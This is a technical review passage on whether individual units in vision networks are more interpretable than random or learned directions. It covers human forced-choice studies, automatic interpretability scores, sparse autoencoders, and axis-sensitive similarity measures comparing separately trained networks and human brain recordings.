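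Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* points out that researchers adjust their procedures until the pictures look right, and that the field has no custom of fixing a procedure in advance. Most of the pictures in Olah and colleagues' 2017 article show channels. If they chose their settings mainly by looking at channels, random directions may have seemed less interpretable partly because the settings did not suit those directions.

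After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, but about half of a random direction's weights are negative, so no activation pattern can point exactly along that direction. The highest possible cosine similarity between the activations and the direction is typically about 0.71, compared with 1 for a single unit. Some of the difficulty with random directions could therefore come from their negative weights rather than from the mixing of many features.

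Other effects could make random directions look more interpretable than they are. Gradient ascent can raise h_p · v by exciting one heavily weighted unit far beyond its natural range. The picture would then show what that unit detects, and an observer would wrongly attribute that meaning to the random direction. A strong learned prior would make almost any direction yield a recognisable object, which would narrow the gap between units and random directions.

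These effects work against each other, and the 2017 article gives no data for estimating their sizes. The later criticism therefore most directly weakens interpretations of single images. The comparison between units and random directions was already weak because it had no recorded procedure. A stronger comparison would fix the settings in advance, draw units and random directions from the same layer, and hide from the raters which images came from units. It would also ask the raters to predict activations on new photographs, since a clear image may still give a false idea of what activates a direction.

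## Neurons compared with learned directions

Olah and colleagues judged by eye whether a picture made a direction interpretable. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used a test with right and wrong answers (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). People look at images that excite a unit, then predict which of two new photographs also excites it. Other researchers have since used the test to compare units with learned directions, which an algorithm fits to a layer's activations, and the learned directions have usually scored higher.

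### The forced-choice task

In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit strongly. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

Borowski and colleagues first tested ten people who knew convolutional networks, using 45 units from GoogLeNet. They drew 36 of the units at random and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants were right 92% of the time when the example images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance.

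The hand-picked units scored slightly higher than the random ones, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not far more interpretable than typical units. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

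Borowski and colleagues made the task easy because they wanted to find the best performance people could reach. In the first experiment, the correct answer always came from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most, and the wrong answer came from the 20 that activated it least.

A unit with several meanings can still get a high score. GoogLeNet's unit for cats, foxes and cars could score 100%. If the examples include some cats and some cars, and one of the new photographs shows a car, a participant can choose the car without finding anything that cats and cars have in common.

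Random directions might also score well, since the images that activate them most strongly can be coherent. Borowski's group tested only single units, so nobody knows what score a random direction in GoogLeNet would get.

### Harder questions and more networks

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked participants for a more specific prediction. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit detects dogs' eyes, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

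The 323 online participants did better than chance even without example images, reaching 60% accuracy. They may have guessed that the unit responded to the main object in the photograph. Accuracy rose to about 67% whether the examples were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. So people can often tell that a photograph will excite a unit without knowing which part of the photograph matters.

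Two years later, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original task to 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect larger networks to do better, because having more units reduces the need for features to share them.

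With photographs as examples, every network scored roughly 80%, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) scored lower than GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million also made little difference.

The scores also depended heavily on the choice of test photographs. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann's group kept the same examples but took the test photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply even there, and almost to chance with synthetic examples. Participants had learned what the unit's top images look like, but this helped them much less with the rest of its range.

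Zimmermann and colleagues state that their 2023 experiment assumes features are axis-aligned. They write that participants' success suggests looking at units is not entirely misguided, but "does not exclude other coding schemes".

### A score without participants

Human experiments are too expensive for whole networks. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of images as people do. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating examples, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a new photograph q and the images in E. The difference

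Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

is large if q looks more like the strongly activating examples. If q⁺ is the correct answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the others, while the wrong one has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3 and −0.05, and because the first is larger, p is above 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

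The scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human participants, close to the limit of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the method to pick the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, before anyone had seen them. The 236 people who then did the task found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones.

The automatic score made it possible to test more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units scored around 0.95 in most networks, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units that were hard to interpret.

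Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. The trend was strong for convolutional and linear layers but weak for batch normalization layers. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that width may correlate with other properties, such as depth.

They also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its units' average interpretability score was above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the images, and then declined as the network became more accurate. They propose that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. If so, units can become harder to interpret as they become more useful to the network.

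### Units against factorised activations

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the forced-choice task to compare units directly with learned directions. The version published in March 2026 covers three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. Of the participants, 392 completed the experiments successfully. The experiments used 80 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

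The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorization. Let A be a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each unit of a layer. The algorithm looks for two smaller matrices, Z and D, that have no negative entries and whose product is as close as possible to A:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D is a learned direction, and Z records how strongly each direction is present in each image. For example, if fur raises one set of units and grass raises another, the algorithm may find a direction for each. A photograph of a dog on a lawn would have large entries in Z for both. Because the entries cannot be negative, directions can only add to each other. This constraint suits a layer whose activations have passed through a ReLU, and it avoids the negative weights that make random directions hard to match.

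For each unit, Colin and colleagues selected the 300 photographs that activated it most and factorised the whole layer's activations for these photographs into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a polysemantic unit's top photographs show both cats and cars, for example, the chosen direction should isolate whichever is more common.

They then took the 2,500 photographs that activated the unit most and the 400 that activated it least, and ranked all 2,900 twice, once by the unit's activation and once by the learned direction. In the first experiment, participants saw nine photographs from the top 150 of a ranking and nine from the bottom 20. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with units or all with learned directions.

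The first experiment revealed a flaw in the task. If the strongly activating photographs show various animals and the weakly activating ones all show monkeys, a participant can reject the new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating photographs with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. If there were too few, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of one breed. In the third experiment, they applied the same control to VGG-16.

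| Network | Matched categories | Accuracy with units | Accuracy with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did significantly better each time. With the control, their advantage in ResNet-50 almost doubled, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so participants were not simply using categories to recognise the learned directions. But when Colin and colleagues inspected the trials, they judged that the control had only partly solved the problem.

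Guessing alone gives 50% accuracy, so the gap is larger than it may look. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, an accuracy of 76.2% would mean they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% would mean about 70%.

Learned directions had a greater advantage over units in deeper layers. Their accuracy rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference may arise because deeper layers represent more complex features and spread them over more units, but the experiment did not test this.

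A direction could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the network's decisions. To check this, Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each unit and each learned direction. They found no significant difference between the two in ResNet-50, but the learned directions mattered slightly more in VGG-16.

The method for choosing the directions may account for part of their advantage. The algorithm looks for patterns shared by a unit's top 300 photographs, and participants saw photographs from a pool that appears to include those 300. A direction fitted to a set of photographs should pick a more coherent group from that set than an axis fixed in advance. Fitting the directions on one set of photographs and testing them on another would show how much this matters.

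The experiment also provides little evidence about a learned basis for a whole layer, because each factorisation covered only the images that activated one unit. Colin and colleagues leave the comparison with such a basis to future work.

### How far the directions lie from units

To measure how close the learned directions are to single units, Colin and colleagues used a formula by Patrik Hoyer. For a direction d in a layer of p units, the score is

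h(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. In a layer of four units, a direction that uses only one unit scores 1. One that weights two units equally scores 0.59, and one that weights all four equally scores 0.

The average score was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction would score 0.40 if it weighted 100 units equally and gave the rest zero weight, and 0.45 if it weighted only about 86 units this way. The typical learned direction is therefore far from any single axis.

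A random direction in such a layer would score only about 0.2, but the higher scores of the learned directions may not mean that they align with individual units, because the ReLU could produce scores this high on its own. If the activations before the ReLU are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the ReLU sets about half of them to zero, and the resulting activation pattern scores about 0.46 even though it has no structure.

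Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet-50's lower score as a sign of greater superposition, but a simple rotation of the features could also lower the score. Each factorisation produced only ten directions, so it could not show that a layer represents more features than it has units.

The choice of directions affected which network looked more interpretable. With units, VGG-16 scored slightly higher than ResNet-50, but the difference was not significant. With learned directions, ResNet-50 scored significantly higher (85.1% against 81.5%). VGG-16 had earlier scored slightly higher on Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic measure (89.3% against 87.4%).

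The ranking is therefore reversed only relative to that earlier result. In Colin's own experiments, the networks tied on units, but ResNet-50 led on learned directions. The sampling could also have contributed, since the 80 ResNet-50 units came from 43 layers and the 80 VGG-16 units from only 11. Still, the result is a good reason not to rank networks by their units alone, because a network may represent clear features that its individual units do not show.

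### Clusters, principal components and labelled combinations

Automated studies have also found directions that outperform individual units. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec used Broden's labels to find them, but labels give a combination of units an advantage over a single unit, because the algorithm can fit the combination's weights to the concept. Methods that don't use labels provide better evidence about whether other directions stand out in the network's activations themselves.

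Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that most activate a direction. The index penalizes polysemantic units more than the forced-choice task does. For example, if three of the five images show cats and two show cars, only four of the ten pairs show the same kind of thing.

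Klindt and colleagues measured similarity with LPIPS, a method that compares the activations two images produce in another trained network. To check LPIPS against human judgments, they used it to answer the trials from the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. It predicted the participants' choices fairly well for the early layers of ResNet-50, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but less well for later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis to a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images from ten classes.

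K-means, which sorts the activation patterns into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction, performed best. Its average index was −0.0159, higher than the averages for the units, principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorization and a sparse autoencoder. The best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188, which was also higher than the units' average. The index has no natural unit of measurement, so the size of the gap between K-means and the autoencoder is hard to interpret.

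This measure somewhat favours K-means, because K-means groups images to which the layer responds similarly, and in an early layer such images are likely to look similar, which raises the index. However, the K-means directions also beat the units at every level of difficulty on an automated forced-choice task. The improvement was largest when the choice depended on colour and smaller when it depended on the category of the image.

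When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained network, the directions from K-means again beat the units. At least some of the gap therefore comes from the images and the network's architecture rather than from learning. Training shifted what the directions captured from simple properties, such as colour, towards categories.

Principal component analysis is a poor test of whether features lie on the axes, because it can miss features that do. Suppose fur and grass each have their own unit, and every image contains exactly one of them. The only activation patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so all the variation lies along (0.71, −0.71). The first principal component measures fur minus grass, even though the units separate the two perfectly. Non-negative matrix factorization with two directions would recover the axes, because no other pair of non-negative directions can produce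 both patterns using non-negative weights. A principal component being harder to interpret than a unit is therefore only weak evidence that the units are special.

### The missing comparison with random directions

These experiments show that some directions are easier to interpret than units, but not whether units are easier to interpret than random directions. Borowski's group tested only units, as did Zimmermann's group in 2021 and 2023. Colin's and Klindt's groups added learned directions but no random ones. Both groups could have obtained the same results in a network whose units are easier to interpret than random directions, like AlexNet, or slightly harder, like ConvNeXt.

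Two studies of ResNet-50 offer some support for ranking learned directions first, units second and random directions last. Godfrey and colleagues found that the network's axes matched fewer concepts after a rotation, and Colin and colleagues found that its units were harder to recognise than learned directions. But the first study measured overlap with Broden's labels and the second measured people's choices, so the two gaps can't be placed on one scale.

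Klindt and colleagues came closest to testing arbitrary mixtures. For every pair of units a and b, they added the two activations, after putting them on a common scale, and calculated

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

where II is the interpretability index. Most pairs had a negative synergy, meaning that the sum was less interpretable than the better of the two units. This might seem to favour the unit axes, but the formula compares one mixture with the better of two units. If all three scores were independent draws from the same distribution, the sum would come out on top only a third of the time.

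A good fraction of the sums scored higher than both of their units, and the examples with the highest synergy look convincing. But with so many pairs, some would score well by luck. Testing the combinations on new images would show which are real.

They also scored points on the line between two K-means centres. The index was high at the centres and dropped sharply between them. This is useful evidence that the K-means directions are better than these particular mixtures, but it doesn't show how the units compare with random directions.

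The automatic score of Zimmermann and colleagues works for any direction, so one test could now easily compare units, random directions and learned directions from the same layer. The random directions should include some with only non-negative weights, because negative weights alone could lower the scores after a ReLU.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

Most recent work on learned directions uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to reconstruct an activation pattern e from a list of numbers z, most of which should be zero:

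e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

Each d is a learned direction, each z is its strength in the current image, and b is a constant. The autoencoder usually has more directions than the layer has units, so it can represent features in superposition. For example, if a layer of two units represents three features, an autoencoder with three directions could in principle find all three, whereas rotating the layer's two axes would still give only two directions.

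In vision, the evidence that these directions are easier to interpret than units is mixed. The autoencoder that Klindt's group tested in 2023 scored better than the units. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference when they used their automatic score to compare a layer's units with two types of sparse autoencoder, in what they describe as a first exploratory analysis. The two studies used different scores, and Zimmermann's penalises a direction less for having two distinct groups of top images.

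In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked whether the usual ways of evaluating sparse autoencoders agree. They studied 27 combinations of three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three sets of images. The study compares autoencoders only with each other, so it cannot settle whether autoencoders are better than units.

Their main score measures how well a language model can predict a direction's activations from its own description of that direction. They divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model describes each of the 16 patches. The language model then reads the patch captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the direction, and proposes a concept such as "water". Using only this concept and the captions, it predicts the activations for patches from five other strongly activating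 images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one setting reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model was using the content of the patches. A low score is harder to interpret, because the captions may leave out whatever the direction responds to.

In a small study, 16 people did the same task for two directions. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the result gives only rough support for the automatic method.

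Other measures often gave different results. The combination with the highest explanation score, 0.43, had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores, which are based on the similarity of the images that activate a direction. The two scores were not correlated across the 27 combinations. Every autoencoder reconstructed most of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction did not guarantee a good explanation either.

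Chiaburu and colleagues also found that autoencoders with sparser activations tended to have directions that were less perpendicular to each other. The version of the superposition hypothesis they examine predicts that a good autoencoder has both sparse activations and nearly perpendicular directions. Their result makes either property on its own an unreliable sign of success, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because the autoencoders may have failed to find the network's features.

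### Competing standards for a single meaning

The measures may disagree partly because researchers mean different things by "monosemantic", the usual word for a unit or direction with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use:

- It responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description captures its behaviour.
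- It has a single causal role in the network.
- It cannot be divided into smaller components.

The experiments on vision networks mostly test the first three. Klindt's index measures the coherence of top images, network dissection tests whether a unit detects a concept, and Chiaburu's score tests a short description. A direction can pass one test and fail another. For example, the ResNet-18 unit for vertical rails has coherent top images but no matching label in Broden.

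*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit has a single meaning if and only if it meets two conditions. It must correspond to one variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria can provide evidence for a single meaning or make a unit easier for people to understand, but they are not enough.

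On this view, the higher scores of learned directions are not decisive. Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars, and the next layer uses its activation the same way for both. Splitting the unit into a cat direction and a car direction would give two coherent sets of images, but the network might not use the directions as separate variables. But if later layers combine this unit with others to distinguish cats from cars, the unit is only part of the code, and the two learned directions would describe the computation better.

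One part of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a method can find variables already known to play a causal role in a model. The results cast doubt on how useful sparse autoencoders are for finding such variables. An autoencoder may therefore find directions that people can recognise without finding the variables that the model uses.

There are also practical reasons to keep studying units. The network's architecture defines them exactly, so they do not depend on a second algorithm or its settings. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorization over sparse autoencoders partly because autoencoders are sensitive to how they are trained. In the 27 combinations that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, the autoencoder's reconstruction also omitted between about 1% and 11% of the variation in the activations. The units together contain all of this variation, even when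 no single unit is easy to describe.

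## Comparisons between separately trained networks and with brains

Experiments with learned directions rely on people, or on models that imitate them, to judge whether a direction is interpretable. Researchers can test whether separately trained networks arrive at the same axes without such judgements. They show two networks the same images, pair up units with similar activations, and repeat the pairing after rotating one network's layer. If the axes are arbitrary, the units should match about as well after the rotation as before.

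Researchers call this question convergent learning, which is also the title of a 2015 paper by Li, Yosinski and colleagues. Answering it requires a similarity measure that changes when the axes rotate, but the most common measures stay the same.

### Why common similarity measures ignore the axes

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams list four popular measures that a rotation leaves unchanged: centred kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each image and one column for each unit. CKA starts from the matrix XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between the activation patterns for every pair of images. If a rotation Q turns X into XQ, this matrix becomes

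(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Since the matrix is the same, so is the CKA score. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activation patterns, which a rotation also preserves. Procrustes distance explicitly searches for the rotation that brings one network's activations closest to the other's:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖

Canonical correlation analysis is more permissive still, because it also ignores stretching and skewing.

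Khosla and Williams point out that the usual argument for these measures, that the next layer's weights can compensate for any change of basis, leaves out the ReLU.

For example, suppose one network has a fur unit and a grass unit, each with activation 0 or 1, and we show it four photographs, with fur only, grass only, both and neither. A second network is the same except that its activations are rotated by 45 degrees, which mixes fur and grass equally in both units. All four measures treat the two layers as identical, although each unit in the first network has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in the second.

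### Measures that pair individual units

To make Procrustes distance depend on the axes, one can allow only reorderings of the units in place of rotations:

d(X, Y) = min_P ‖X − YP‖

Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders columns without mixing them. This one-to-one matching distance ignores the order of the units, which is arbitrary, but it increases if one network uses several units to represent what the other represents with one.

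Brown and colleagues use a closely related score, the permutation correlation. For a layer of n units with activations X¹ in one network and X² in the other, it is

max_p Σ_i Cov(X¹_i, X²_p(i))

where p assigns each unit in the first network a different partner in the second, and Cov is the covariance of their activations. If every unit's activations have an average of zero and a length of one across the images, the squared distance between two units is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. The pairing with the smallest total distance is then also the one with the highest total correlation.

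Two layers of 256 units can be paired in more than 10^500 ways, too many for a computer to try. It can still find the best pairing efficiently by treating this as a transport problem. Imagine that each unit in the first layer is a warehouse holding one tonne of goods, each unit in the second layer needs one tonne, and delivering a tonne costs the squared distance between the two units. Warehouses may split their loads, but at least one cheapest plan involves no splitting, and that plan gives the best one-to-one pairing.

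The transport picture also led Khosla and Williams to a measure for layers of different widths. If the first layer has N_x units and the second N_y, each warehouse holds 1/N_x tonnes and each destination needs 1/N_y. Some loads now have to be split. The soft matching correlation is the highest average correlation that any such plan achieves:

s(X, Y) = max_P Σ_ij P_ij r_ij

where P_ij is the amount sent from unit i to unit j. For layers of equal width, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

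Semi-matching is a simpler option that pairs each unit in one layer with the most similar unit in the other, and several units can share a partner. Khosla and Williams show that this favours wide layers. Suppose one network has units for fur and grass, a second has units for sky and water, and a third has units for all four, and the four concepts are uncorrelated. Under semi-matching, both small networks match the large one perfectly, although they have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart. The bias towards wide layers matters less in a rotation test, because a rotation does not change the number of axes.

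Interpreting these scores requires a baseline. If 256 units were uncorrelated and equally variable, a random rotation of the layer would reduce its match with the original from 1 to below 0.2. But units in real networks are often correlated. If most units in a layer become more active for bright images, a random mixture of them will usually vary with brightness too, so it will correlate with many units in another network. A correlation of 0.5 between paired units could therefore reflect shared axes or a shared response to brightness. Measuring how much the score falls after a rotation helps to distinguish these explanations.

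### Vision networks match better before a rotation

Khosla and Williams began with the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where the filters can be displayed as small images. Many of the 64 filters are visibly edge detectors. After a random rotation, hardly any trace of edge detection remains, yet the two sets of filters are equivalent under Procrustes distance, CKA and canonical correlation analysis.

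Filters in deeper layers are hard to interpret by eye, so Khosla and Williams compared activations. They trained copies of ResNet20, a small image classifier, from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then rotated one copy's layer by increasing amounts, as Bau and colleagues had done with AlexNet. In both an early and a late convolutional layer, the soft matching correlation was highest in the standard basis and declined gradually as the rotation increased.

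The same decline appeared in comparisons of ResNet20 with VGG16, and of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Two networks therefore do not need the same architecture or the same training images to share axes. But both architectures are convolutional and use ReLUs, and both datasets contain small natural photographs, so the range of conditions is fairly narrow.

Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units do not appear to have a meaning that people can name, and the match gives these units the same weight as a shared lamp detector. The advantage over rotated axes also shows only that the match is better than chance, and they describe the bases as similar but "obviously not identical".

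All of these networks were trained, so the comparisons don't show how much of the standard basis's advantage comes from training. The standard basis could have some advantage even between two untrained networks. Their filters come from the same random distribution, so a few will resemble each other by chance, and the ReLU then acts on each filter separately. A rotated axis mixes many filters and may not resemble any single filter in the other network.

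### The same test with hearing and with the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to brain recordings in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They first presented the work at a vision science conference, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study in 2026. It covers networks for vision and hearing and the parts of the human brain that process sights and sounds.

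Their score is a form of semi-matching. For each unit in the target system, they find the unit in the other system with the highest correlation on one set of stimuli. To guard against lucky matches, they then measure each pair's correlation on new stimuli and average over all target units. In functional MRI data, the "units" are voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons.

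Khosla and colleagues found that axes were consistent between different people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. In each case, the standard basis matched better than random rotations of it.

They also addressed a limitation of the original rotation experiment in network dissection, which compared units only with random directions. An algorithm can search for the rotation that best matches the target, and that rotation's score serves as a ceiling, while the score of random axes serves as a floor. If random axes scored 0.2, units 0.45 and the best rotation 0.5, the units would be five sixths of the way from random to best. If the best rotation scored 0.9 instead, the units would have the same advantage over random axes but be only about a third of the way to the best score. De Varda and colleagues,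 whose team includes Khosla, report that the standard basis comes much closer to the ceiling in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain than in language models.

This is stronger evidence for special axes than an advantage over random rotations alone. However, the ceiling is the best match with the axes of a particular target network or brain, so a basis near the ceiling need not be the easiest one for people to interpret. The closer match between units of different networks is therefore compatible with Colin and colleagues' finding that people recognise learned directions more easily.

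Agreement between two people's brains has more possible explanations than agreement between two networks, because people share genes, anatomy and much of their experience. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* argues that the brain's axes for faces, places and food cannot be explained only by how much these things matter to people, since networks also develop units selective for particular classes without any information about what those classes mean to people.

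A measure that depends on the axes can also detect differences between networks that other measures miss. Khosla and Williams (2023) compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs three times. Two were convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were vision transformers, one of which took its input from a ResNet-50. The researchers examined three pathways in the visual system: the ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with object recognition, and the dorsal and lateral streams, which they associate with functions such as action recognition and social perception.

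When they predicted each voxel from a weighted sum of all of a network's units, the results were similar for every network and did not distinguish the streams. With soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks fitted it better than they fitted the other two streams. Neuroscientists would expect a network trained to recognise objects to fit the ventral stream best. The result suggests that matching single units carries real information, although this comparison did not include a rotation.

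*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways and their alignment to neural networks* analyses brain activity at a level between single voxels and overall geometry. It factorises the activity in each pathway into sparse components, some of which respond to faces, places, bodies, text and food in the ventral stream, and to social interaction, implied motion and hands in the lateral stream. It then treats two images as similar if the same component is likely to process both. Because an algorithm fits these components to the data, the method is closer to Colin and colleagues' use of learned directions than to a test of the voxel axes.

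Other comparisons show limits to the resemblance between networks and brains. Dipani and Ratan Murty, in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, searched 35 networks for units selective for categories such as faces and scenes, using the same images that neuroscientists use to find such regions in people. The selectivity they found differed systematically from that of the human visual cortex. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* examines the brain's face, body and place areas using 515 photographs that all eight participants had seen three times, and its title gives the same conclusion. A face unit can resemble a face voxel more than any random mixture does and still respond differently to many images.

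The role of the activation function is also uncertain. Robinson (2025), in *What governs emergence brain like specialized neurons*, found that specialised units resembling those in the brain can also emerge in layers with no activation function on their output. A layer therefore does not need a ReLU directly after it for its units to resemble axes in the brain.

### Wider networks do not converge on one basis

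Brown and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about convergence. They asked whether two trained networks of practical width are the same apart from the order of their units. In theory this must be true of infinitely wide networks, because the randomness in the starting weights averages out.

Earlier research had given some reason to think that separately trained networks represent the same things with their units in a different order. If they do, one should be able to reorder the units of one network, average its weights with those of the other, and get a network that still works. To test this, researchers measure the barrier, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of weights. For wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, reordering reduced the barrier to less than two percentage points of error. For networks trained on ImageNet, the barrier after reordering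 also fell with width, but remained large.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a lower barrier meant that the units matched better. They trained pairs of ResNet20s at widths up to 32 times the original and measured the permutation correlation between the networks in each pair, averaged over all layers. A correlation near 1 would mean that the two networks had nearly the same units. The correlation stayed almost constant as width increased, even though the barrier fell.

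They then looked for another explanation of the falling barrier. It also fell with width when they did not reorder the units. When they averaged a trained network with one that had random weights of the same overall size, wider networks lost less accuracy. A network with random weights has no learned features for the trained one to match, so it acts as noise. Wide networks evidently tolerate noise better, which would make two of them easier to average whether or not their units correspond.

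Brown and colleagues also compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones. At every width except the narrowest, the untrained pairs had a higher permutation correlation. They took this as evidence against convergent learning, at least for single units, because training had made the units of separate networks less alike.

Giving networks the same early layers can make them share a basis. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks significantly increased the permutation correlation in ConvNeXts trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

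Brown and colleagues also joined the early layers of one ConvNeXt to the later layers of another without any adjustment. Freezing the shared blocks reduced the combined networks' error. So later layers with different starting weights can develop compatible axes when their input already has the same axes. Both kinds of network have a residual stream that carries information forward from the early blocks, and Brown and colleagues suspected that this stream helps pass the basis on.

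### How far the two findings conflict

Khosla and Williams found that units match better across networks than rotated axes do, and Brown and colleagues found that the units are far from identical. Both groups studied ResNet20, and their results are compatible. For example, if the average correlation between paired units were 0.4 in the standard basis and 0.2 after a rotation, the axes would not be arbitrary, but the networks would still not share one basis.

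The comparison with untrained networks is harder to reconcile with the idea that training leads to common axes. However, a high match between untrained networks does not show that their axes are special. An untrained network may respond mostly to a few coarse properties of an image, such as its brightness. Many of its units would then vary together, and random mixtures of them would match another untrained network almost as well as the units do. The following invented numbers show how training could reduce the match while making the axes less arbitrary:

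| Pair of networks | Match in the standard basis | Match after a rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Trained | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In this example, the last column shows that the trained networks share axes much more than the untrained ones do, although the first column alone would suggest that training makes networks diverge. Training replaces a few coarse responses with many specific ones, which gives two networks more ways to differ. The overall match can therefore fall even as the remaining similarity becomes concentrated in single units.

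It is not known whether ResNet20 behaves like this. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and with a perfect match, but did not test rotated networks. Khosla and Williams compared standard and rotated bases only in trained networks. The missing experiment would test both trained and untrained networks in both bases, using the same layers. If rotation lowered the scores of untrained networks as much as those of trained ones, the standard basis's advantage would come from the architecture, and Brown and colleagues' doubts about convergent learning would be justified.

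A perfect correlation may also be too strict a standard. Two networks that make different mistakes probably do not encode exactly the same information, and if so, no choice of axes could give a correlation of 1. The correlation after the best rotation is a fairer upper limit, because it measures how well the units could match given what the two layers represent.

### A weaker effect in language models

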